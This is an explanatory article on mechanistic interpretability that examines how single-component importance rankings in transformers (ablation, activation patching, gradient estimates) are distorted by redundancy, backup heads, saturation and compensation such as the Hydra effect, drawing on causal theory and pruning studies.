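# Redundant components in neural networks and what single-component importance rankings reveal

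## What does it mean to rank a network's components by importance?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations, whose settings (the weights) are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network produces a particular behaviour. Because networks are large, researchers usually start by looking for the components that matter most to the behaviour, where a component is any part they can alter separately from the rest. They give each component an importance score, which measures how much the behaviour depends on it, and sort the scores into an importance ranking. They then often describe the mechanism in terms of the few components at the top of the ranking, out of hundreds or hundreds of thousands.

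Whether the list is suitable for that use depends on what the scores measure, and the scores depend on how the network is built. Most of the relevant experiments are on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model receives a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each position in the text starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token there. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the list has 768 entries. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own.

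Attention heads and neurons both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the streams at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. The heads in each layer are followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is made up of neurons. A neuron combines the entries of the stream into one number, applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds its own output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream.

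GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines more recent models, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A ranking of neurons is therefore much longer than a ranking of heads.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary token. The products are the logits, one score per token, and a further function (softmax) converts them into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write each logit as a sum with one term per component:

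logit(w) = e(x) · u(w) + Σ c(x) · u(w), summed over all components c

Here x is the input, e(x) is the original token vector, c(x) is the vector that component c writes at the final position, and u(w) is the unembedding column for token w. Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the terms in the equation add up exactly only if we hold that factor fixed at its value for x.

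### The indirect-object prompt

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the test case that many later papers reuse. GPT-2 small receives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Both names are available in the text, and the right one is the name that occurs only once. As a measure of success they took the logit difference:

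LD(x) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Across 100,000 prompts of this form, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the mean difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the other name in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since other words can follow "to".

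*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives good reasons for using a difference of logits instead of a probability. If a component raises the logits of both names equally, because a name fits the gap, its effect cancels out in the subtraction. A component that adds 2 to one name's logit also changes the difference by 2 whatever the rest of the network has contributed, but it may raise that name's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, the difference hides which of the two logits moved. If a model gives "John" the higher logit, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower that logit and so look like progress towards "Mary".

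### Scores for a single component

The simplest score follows from the sum above. It is the direct effect, a component's own term in the logit difference:

direct effect of c = c(x) · [u(Mary) − u(John)]

For a neuron, c(x) is its activation times its output vector. The calculation doesn't alter the network, and it counts only what the component itself writes towards one name or the other. It leaves out the component's effect on later components, which can be a serious omission. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the answer by changing which name later heads attend to. Such a head could write nothing towards either name and still determine the answer.

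Catching such influence requires changing the component and letting the rest of the network recompute. Ablation does this by replacing the component's output with some other value v:

ablation effect of c = LD(x) − LD(x, with c(x) replaced by v)

A positive result means that the logit difference fell without the component's normal output. Because every later component responds to the altered stream, the result is a total effect. The variants differ in the choice of v:

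- Zero ablation sets v to 0, as though the component had written nothing.
- Mean ablation sets v to the average of c over a reference set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies.
- Resample ablation sets v to c(x′), the component's output on one other prompt x′.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They attribute this to zero being an arbitrary value, and to the possibility that later components depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, averaging over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one of the names occurs twice, which is part of what the task requires. A description of "the effect of removing head c" therefore needs to state what replaced the head's output.

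If no later component changed its output in response to an ablation, the total effect of a head in GPT-2 small's last layers would be close to its direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the two effects for every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and repeated the comparison in other models. For many heads in the later layers, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less than the direct effect, because other parts of the network compensated for some of the head's lost contribution.

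Activation patching makes the replacement more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance the prompt above as the clean prompt x, and as the corrupted prompt x′ the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". The next step is to run the model on one prompt and store its activations, then run it on the other while overwriting a single component's activation with the stored one, and record the logit difference. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen x′; researchers call it noising. The opposite direction, denoising, has its own formula:

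denoising effect of c = LD(x′, with c(x′) replaced by c(x)) − LD(x′)

Noising tests whether the component's normal activation is necessary to keep the right answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Both results also depend on the pair of prompts. A head that only signals that a name should come next has the same output on x and x′, so patching it changes nothing and it scores zero, even if it is important for finishing the sentence sensibly.

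All these interventions cost one run of the model per component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that replaces the rerun with a linear estimate. For the noising direction it reads:

gradient estimate for c = [c(x) − c(x′)] · ∂LD/∂c, with the gradient taken at x

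The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the component's output, including through effects on later components. Multiplying it by the difference in the component's output between the two runs estimates the effect of a real patch. Two forward runs and one backward run (the pass that computes gradients) are enough to estimate this for every component. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons this way and notes that a neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

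Linear estimates work best for small changes. Nanda found them decent for the output of a single head but bad for a whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues therefore sort components by the absolute size of the estimate, then check the top ones with real patches. Li and Subramani use a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

### Rankings on one input and over a dataset

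Once an input, an output measure and a score are chosen, sorting the components by score gives a ranking for that input. The ranking depends on whether they are sorted by absolute size or signed value. Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently write against the correct name. These heads rank near the top by absolute size but at the bottom by signed value.

Scores from a single prompt also depend on incidental details of its wording. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small has a built-in bias of about one unit towards "John", the more common name, on a prompt where the total difference is about three. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged removes this bias. Such effects are the usual argument for a dataset ranking, which orders components by their average score over many inputs.

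Averaging can, however, produce an order that holds on none of the inputs. If heads A, B and C each score 3 on a different one of three prompts and 0 on the other two, while head D scores 2 on all three, then D ranks first across the dataset, with an average of 2 against 1 for each of the others. Yet another head beats D on every prompt. The result also depends on whether signs are dropped before or after averaging. A head that scores +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero, but its absolute scores average 2. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution by averaging first and then dropping the sign, but in their gradient estimate they drop the sign first so that opposite effects do not cancel. A dataset ranking, unlike a per-input ranking, therefore depends on the rule used to combine scores across inputs.

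The difference between ranking components for one input and ranking them for a whole task seems to depend heavily on the size of the component. Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including the indirect-object task, and kept the top 10% of components on each example. They then measured how much of each example's list consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the lists for that task. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for single neurons, so a list of the task's typical neurons leaves out nearly all of the neurons that score highest on a typical input. The high figure for heads and blocks may owe more to blocks that matter everywhere than to a steady order among heads, because MLP blocks are few and large, and they are heavily overrepresented in the lists (they fill more than 90% of them for the Gemma 2 models under the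 same scoring method).

### Three claims that a ranking may support

Researchers use importance rankings to support claims of different strength. The weakest is that removing a component affects the network's output. An ablation score is direct evidence for this claim, but only for the prompts, replacement value and output measure used. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring how necessary the head was. They add that the change may depend on which other components are present. A large score therefore supports the claim, but a small one does not show that the component does nothing.

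A large effect on the logit difference doesn't by itself show that a component does a particular job, because many explanations are compatible with it. Wang and colleagues called three heads "name movers" because they thought these heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They supported this with separate tests. The heads attended strongly to the indirect object, and when they were fed names directly, their output placed the same name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Li and Subramani's results give a reason to run such tests. Using the same gradient-based scores, they found that removing a task's own top heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. A component may therefore rank high for indirect objects because the model needs it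 for almost every task.

A ranking does not establish the strongest claim, that the top components together are the mechanism. A mechanism is an account of which operations produce the behaviour, in what order, and which components carry them out, and a ranking contains neither operations nor order. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect it directly while B receives A's output and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching whole components one at a time gives the same picture in both cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which alters a component's output only along a chosen connection. Separate scores also don't show that the leading components suffice as a group. That requires testing the group, for example by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda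 therefore regard one-at-a-time sweeps as exploratory, a source of hypotheses for such tests to confirm or reject.

All three claims are harder to support when a network has redundancy, meaning that one component can supply some or all of what another supplies to the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over copying the name once the name movers were removed. If either of two heads can supply "Mary", removing one may change little, and a detail of the prompt may decide which scores higher. A ranking may therefore partly reflect the input, the choice of score, and which of several near-equivalent components happened to lead, rather than how the network produces the behaviour. How much it reflects these factors may well depend on whether the claim is about removal, a component's job or the mechanism.

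## Why can redundant components score low or exchange ranks?

Two components are enough to show how far redundancy can distort a ranking. As an illustration, take an output that depends only on components A and B, and that equals 1 when both work normally and 0 when we ablate both. The single effects are the ablation effects of A and of B, and the joint effect is the drop in output when we ablate both at once. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects:

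interaction = joint effect − (effect of A + effect of B)

A and B might combine in any of these four ways:

| Case | Output without A | Output without B | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B is a backup for A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |

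In the additive case, each score is a component's share of the output, so the ranking orders components by contribution, as most readers would assume. When either component suffices, both score 0, the same as a component that does nothing, even though removing both eliminates the output. When the output needs both, each scores 1. These scores add up to twice the output, so a score of 1 cannot mean that a component produces the whole output alone.

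In the backup case, B contributes nothing while A works and 0.7 once A is removed. A therefore has an ablation score of only 0.3, even though it produces the whole output on a normal run. B's ablation effect and direct effect are both 0, so scores from the intact network can miss a dormant backup. The 0.7 is realistic, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. They add that the original component can usually still be detected, because 30% of a large effect is still fairly large.

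The interaction also equals the effect of A with B ablated, minus the effect of A with B in place. In the backup case that is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A positive interaction therefore means A matters more once B is gone, as we would expect if B can compensate for losing A. A negative interaction means A matters less without B.

Noising and denoising can give component A opposite scores because they leave its partner, B, in different states. Noising corrupts A while B stays clean. Denoising restores A while B stays corrupted, so it measures A's effect without B's help. Denoising gives A a score of 1 where either component suffices and 0 where the output needs both, and noising does the reverse. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and call an additive arrangement an ADDER gate. They used the difference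 between noising and denoising to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They labeled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did.

They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the sorting rule, since an OR connection is by definition one that noising missed. The sources of the connections are more informative. OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

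### Interactions in trained networks

The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups have a large positive interaction. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the single ablation effects of these eleven heads, measured as drops in the correct name's lead, add up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together lowered the lead by 1.30, about half of its normal value of 2.57, so the interaction is +0.63. The effects in a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Interactions can also occur between components of different types. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies the same formula to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pairing one head with one MLP block on each of three prompts, and reports non-negligible interactions on all three.

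Papers disagree on what the sign means. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also subtracts the summed effects from the joint effect, as above, but it treats a negative result as redundancy and a positive one as coupling. For attention heads and MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, the joint effect fell short of the sum by 1.806, or about 24%. The paper interprets this single, unreplicated measurement as a sign that the two pathways overlap. They may well overlap, but a shortfall also appears when one component only passes on what the other supplies, because removing either one destroys the same signal, even though neither could replace the other. When a paper reports "redundancy", readers therefore have to check whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum.

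A positive interaction doesn't prove redundancy either if the output measure has a threshold. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 logits, and A and B each add 2 to that lead. Ablating one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but ablating both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. The effects on the logits are additive (2 for each component, 4 for both). If we measure only whether the answer is correct, the effects are 0 for each component and 1 for both, so it looks as if either component is enough on its own.

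In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and ablated units in its first hidden layer, which had 20. Ablating some pairs of units reduced accuracy by more than the two single ablations combined. With one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. Meyes and colleagues took this as a sign of redundancy, but it could also happen if both units added to the correct digit's lead in score over the other digits.

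*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) counts how often ablation changes the answer in models that take both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The paper treats these percentages as rates of redundancy. However, single ablations still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and much of the result may therefore come from many modest, additive contributions.

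Even in logits, the interaction between two components can depend on a third. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of the components A, B and C work. With C in place, either A or B is enough, and their interaction is +1. With C ablated, the output needs both A and B, and their interaction is −1. The average over the two conditions is 0, as if A and B did not interact. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number per pair cannot represent both redundancy and its opposite, synergy. Their proof covers a special case in which the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. They propose two numbers for each pair, the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy found in any context. For A and B in the example above, both would be 1.

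The number of tests needed for such a full description grows quickly with the number of components. For the indirect-object task, Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads and could distinguish redundant backup heads from pairs with synergy. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing pairs is not always enough, because if any one of three components suffices, ablating any two of them changes nothing.

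### Saturating outputs

Redundancy can also arise without one component taking over from another, when a later part of the network stops responding once its input is strong enough. In a simple model, components A and B contribute a and b, and the output is min(1, a + b), so any input above 1 makes no difference. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the output is 1. It falls to 0.7 without A and to 0.8 without B, so A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.2. The joint effect of removing both is 1, which exceeds the sum of their scores by 0.5, so the interaction is +0.5.

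As long as neither contribution exceeds 1 by itself but their sum does, the scores follow a simple rule:

effect of A = 1 − b

effect of B = 1 − a

A's score therefore depends only on B's strength. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves A's score at 0.3 and lowers B's from 0.2 to 0.1. If another input gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, the scores swap and B ranks first with 0.3 against A's 0.2, although the network combines the two contributions in the same way.

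Saturation can also make strong components rank below a weaker one. If a third component C adds 0.4 to the output by a separate route that does not saturate, it scores 0.4 and ranks first, although A and B each contribute nearly twice as much. Gradient estimates understate A and B even more. When a + b is 1.5, a small change in either contribution has no effect on the output, so the gradient and both components' estimated scores are 0. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that gradient-based searches in the noising direction cannot find any of the connections in an OR gate.

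### How often near-ties change places

In the saturating model, shifting each contribution by 0.1 was enough to exchange the ranks. Scores in real networks also vary from prompt to prompt, and a simple statistical model shows how often two similar components should change places as a result. Suppose that the effects of A and B across inputs are jointly normal, with means μA and μB, standard deviations σA and σB, and correlation ρ. The difference between the two effects is then normal as well, and the chance that B outranks A on a given input is

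P(B above A) = Φ(−(μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take means of 1.0 and 0.9, standard deviations of 0.3 and a correlation of zero. The difference has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.424, and Φ(−0.1/0.424) = Φ(−0.236) = 0.41. B therefore outranks A on about 41% of inputs, even though A has the higher mean.

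The dataset ranking is much more stable. Averaging over n independent inputs divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n, which multiplies the number inside Φ by √n. With 100 inputs this gives Φ(−2.36) = 0.009, so the averages come out in the wrong order about 1% of the time. Even the correct ranking of the averages is wrong on about 41% of individual inputs. A larger dataset cannot reduce that percentage, because it reflects real differences between inputs rather than measurement error.

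The same formula shows what happens with other correlations and wider gaps, keeping both standard deviations at 0.3:

| Gap between means | Correlation | Inputs on which B outranks A | Chance that averages over 100 inputs are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 42% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 37% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 23% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 24% | below 0.0001% |
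| 0.6 | 0 | 8% | below 0.0001% |

A positive correlation makes exchanges rarer, because a prompt that raises one effect tends to raise the other. If one component tends to be strong where the other is weak, the correlation is negative and exchanges become slightly more common. Widening the gap reduces exchanges more than a moderate correlation does, but even with a gap of one standard deviation and no correlation, B still has the larger effect on about a quarter of inputs.

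Two additive components with unrelated functions would exchange ranks as often as two redundant ones if their effects had the same means, spreads and correlation, so frequent exchanges alone are not evidence that one component can replace another. Redundancy does make close scores more likely. When either component suffices, both score near zero, and small differences between prompts decide their order.

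### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long known of cases in which removing a cause doesn't change the effect. A common test for a cause, also used in law, is whether the effect would have failed to occur without it. David Lewis made this test precise in 1973. On his account, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. Ablation applies much the same test to a component of a network.

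The test fails under overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so neither throw passes the test. The test also fails under preemption. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw shatters the bottle, but the bottle would have shattered without her throw because Billy's rock was on its way.

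Lewis tried to handle preemption by counting C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences links them. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, show that this does not solve the bottle case. Once Billy's rock would have arrived, the bottle would be broken even if it had been intact a moment earlier, so the chain of dependences from Suzy's throw has a gap. The chain test can also count too many things as causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

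Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applied these ideas to neural networks and concluded that interpretability methods systematically miss redundant causes. Backup heads are cases of preemption. Ablation finds the main head, but it finds the backup only in a further round, after the main head has been removed. Overdetermination is harder to deal with because both components score low, so the scores don't indicate where to look. In Mueller's example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, much like the saturating model above. The two neurons may detect different things. For example, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and both might raise the activation of a neuron that predicts country names. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would show that they respond to different terms.

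Even if a redundant component still shows a partial effect because networks are continuous, Mueller argues that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, which turns partial effects back into a yes or no. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the omissions will be concentrated in those kinds and will bias the resulting picture of the network, so missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search.

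Mueller also acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often just add up. Later results from GPT-2 small strengthen the evidence but don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues found connections that look like OR gates, but in a small model and with a sorting rule that favours that result. The eleven heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* have a large positive interaction, but their individual effects are not all zero, and many of them are backups, which makes them closer to preemption. Partial redundancy is therefore much better supported than the pure case, in which every component's individual score is zero.

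### Testing a cause with its alternatives held fixed

The usual reply to these cases is that the test needs a better control. Halpern and Pearl allow a researcher to hold other variables at chosen values while testing a cause. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. If we hold either match unlit, the fire depends on the other, so both count as causes. The equivalent in a network is to ablate B, then measure the effect of ablating A.

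Without some restriction, this would also make Billy's throw a cause in the preemption case, since the bottle depends on it if Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that the outcome still occur when we keep the suspected cause, hold the alternatives at their chosen values, and return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed when Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives. A dormant backup fails in the same way because it wrote nothing on this input, even though it could have produced the output.

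To apply the condition, we need to know more than who threw and whether the bottle broke. Halpern and Pearl point out that a model with only those facts cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy, and needs a variable for whose rock hit. Ablation scores have the same limitation. If two components both write the full answer, ablating either one alone has an effect of 0, and ablating both has an effect of 1. The scores are the same if one component writes the answer and the other is a perfect backup that writes it only when the first is ablated. Direct effects can distinguish the two cases, because on a normal run both components write to the output in the first case and only one does in the second.

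Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter rule, under which other variables may be held only at the values they actually had. This handles preemption neatly. Billy's rock did not in fact hit, and with that held fixed the bottle depends on Suzy's throw. In a network, it means freezing B at its normal output while ablating A. Applied to the four cases in the first table, the different controls give A quite different scores:

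| Case | B free to respond | B ablated | B frozen at its normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B is a backup for A | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Freezing B restores A's full score in the backup case but leaves A's score unchanged where either component suffices, because B's normal output is already enough. Halpern's rule therefore treats the two sufficient causes as parts of one joint cause, while the earlier definition counts each as a separate cause. Halpern sees advantages in both answers and doubts that anyone can show convincingly that one definition is right. Similarly, a ranking can credit two interchangeable heads separately or only as a pair. Averaging A's effect with and without B, as Shapley values do, gives 0.5 both where either component suffices and where the output needs both, so the average doesn't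 distinguish the two cases.

All these controls assume that the researcher already knows what the alternatives are. With a backup, ablating the leading component gives the search a starting point, but with overdetermination there may be none, and Mueller considers it infeasible to test every combination. The suggested compromises are to build up sets of components greedily, to use more varied inputs, and to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. An injection can reveal a component that is sufficient for the behaviour even when its ablation score is zero. A greedy search is less reliable for this purpose because its order can decide which of two equivalent components ends up in the circuit. If it removes A first and the output survives, B then appears essential, and the reverse happens if it removes B first.

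## What happens when the top-ranked components are removed?

The first large experiments on removing attention heads began with the lowest-ranked ones. Two 2019 papers on this procedure, known as pruning, both found that a trained transformer can lose many heads before its output gets noticeably worse. Later experiments removed the top-ranked heads, and there too the output often changed much less than the heads' direct effects would suggest.

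### Pruning from the bottom

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge how two sentences relate logically. They first zero-ablated one head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and in half of those 8 cases the translations improved. They concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

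To find out how many heads could go at once, they needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g, which is 1 when the head is in place and 0 when it is removed, and scored the head by how sensitive the model's error L is to the gate:

score of head h = average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂g|

Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable damage, but performance fell sharply after that. So the models depended on most of their heads, even though almost any one could be removed alone with little damage. Pruning worked less well when the heads were ordered by the effect of ablating each one alone, which suggests that a near-zero ablation effect is a poor guide to which heads can be removed together.

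The damage also depended on which layer the heads were in. In most layers, one well-chosen head was enough, but some layers needed several. The largest drop came in the last layer of heads that the translation model's decoder uses to read the encoded source sentence. Keeping only the best head in that layer lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match human ones, by more than 13 points from 36.

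To check whether the same heads mattered on other data, Michel and colleagues repeated the single ablations on a second test set for each model, with the same task but a different kind of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same, so they called the most important heads "universally" important. That is fair for the top of the list, but at a correlation of 0.5 the effects on one set account for only a quarter of the variance on the other, so the order further down could differ considerably. In a smaller translation model, they found that the ranking took time to form. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the damage from pruning depended on how many heads they removed but hardly on which ones. From epoch 10 onwards, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep at least 85% of the score.

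Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ranked encoder heads by relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network, dividing the predicted word's logit among the parts that contributed to it. In each layer a few heads received much more relevance than the others, and many of these had recognisable attention patterns. Some attended to the neighbouring word, others to a word in a particular grammatical relation (such as a verb's subject), and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

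"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention: Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting ..." tested whether a translation model needs all 48 of its encoder heads. It attached a trainable gate to each head and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. For English-to-Russian translation, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. The heads that attended to neighbouring words or to grammatical relations were removed last.

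The two 2019 experiments tested different things, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the other paper's, which look much less dramatic. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the surviving heads could learn to do what the lost heads had done. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate instead. Their result shows that ten heads are enough after retraining, but the other 38 may still have contributed to the original model.

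A theoretical model offers one reason why a network might have more heads than it needs. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a simplified attention layer with H heads learns to pick out a relevant token that can vary along F hidden features. With modified forms of softmax, about H − F heads could be removed without significant loss, leaving roughly one per feature. Nobody knows F for a real language model, so the rule is hard to check outside the simplified model.

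### The name movers and their backups

The best-known case of removing top-ranked components involves the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", which marks the name as repeated. Induction heads supply the same information by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this signal to the end of the prompt and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads in the last few layers then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

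Attention alone could not establish the last step, because a head can attend to "Mary" and then push the output away from that name. Wang and colleagues therefore fed names directly to the heads and checked whether the same names came out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified the same three heads with a related method. It first selected heads that attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and whose weights turn a name's vector into a push towards that name. The three heads with the largest direct effects in this group were the three name movers.

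The backups came to light when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again. Eight heads, all in the last three layers, now wrote towards the correct name in a way that qualified them as replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured what each group is worth, using zero ablation and a normal lead of 2.57 for the correct name:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
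|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all three name movers lowers the lead by only 0.28, or 11%, although their direct effects add up to 2.52. Removing the eight backups lowers it by about as much, so ablation effects don't show which group normally contributes more. Direct effects do, since the backups contribute only 0.57 on a normal run. The table also shows that the redundancy is between the two groups. Within each group, the joint effect is close to the sum of the single effects, but removing both groups lowers the lead by 1.30, compared with the 0.58 expected from adding the two group effects.

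*Conditional Co-Ablation*'s own figures show that the eight backups supply only about half of the heads' compensation, although the paper attributes the small loss to them. After the name movers were removed, the backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. Those other heads are outside the documented list, and some may only have stopped writing against the correct name.

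The backups also respond gradually. When the experimenters scaled the name movers' output down by a quarter, a half and three quarters before removing it altogether, the average damage from ablating one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 at full strength to 0.104 at zero. On a normal run, for example, one head in layer 10 already gives 29% of its attention to "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the lead. Without the name movers, it adds 0.21. "Dormant" is therefore a slight exaggeration for these heads, which already contribute weakly on a normal run.

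### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a larger model than GPT-2 small and on a broader task than the names task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated a whole attention layer or MLP layer at a time, rather than single heads, by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They averaged over 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results. They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token, relative to the average logit.

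For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than its ablation effect. If later layers did not compensate, the ablation effect should be at least as large, since ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two scores also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where little of the network remains to respond. Ranking layers by direct effect could therefore produce a quite different order from ranking them by ablation effect.

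To see where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation, and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before), summed over all later layers

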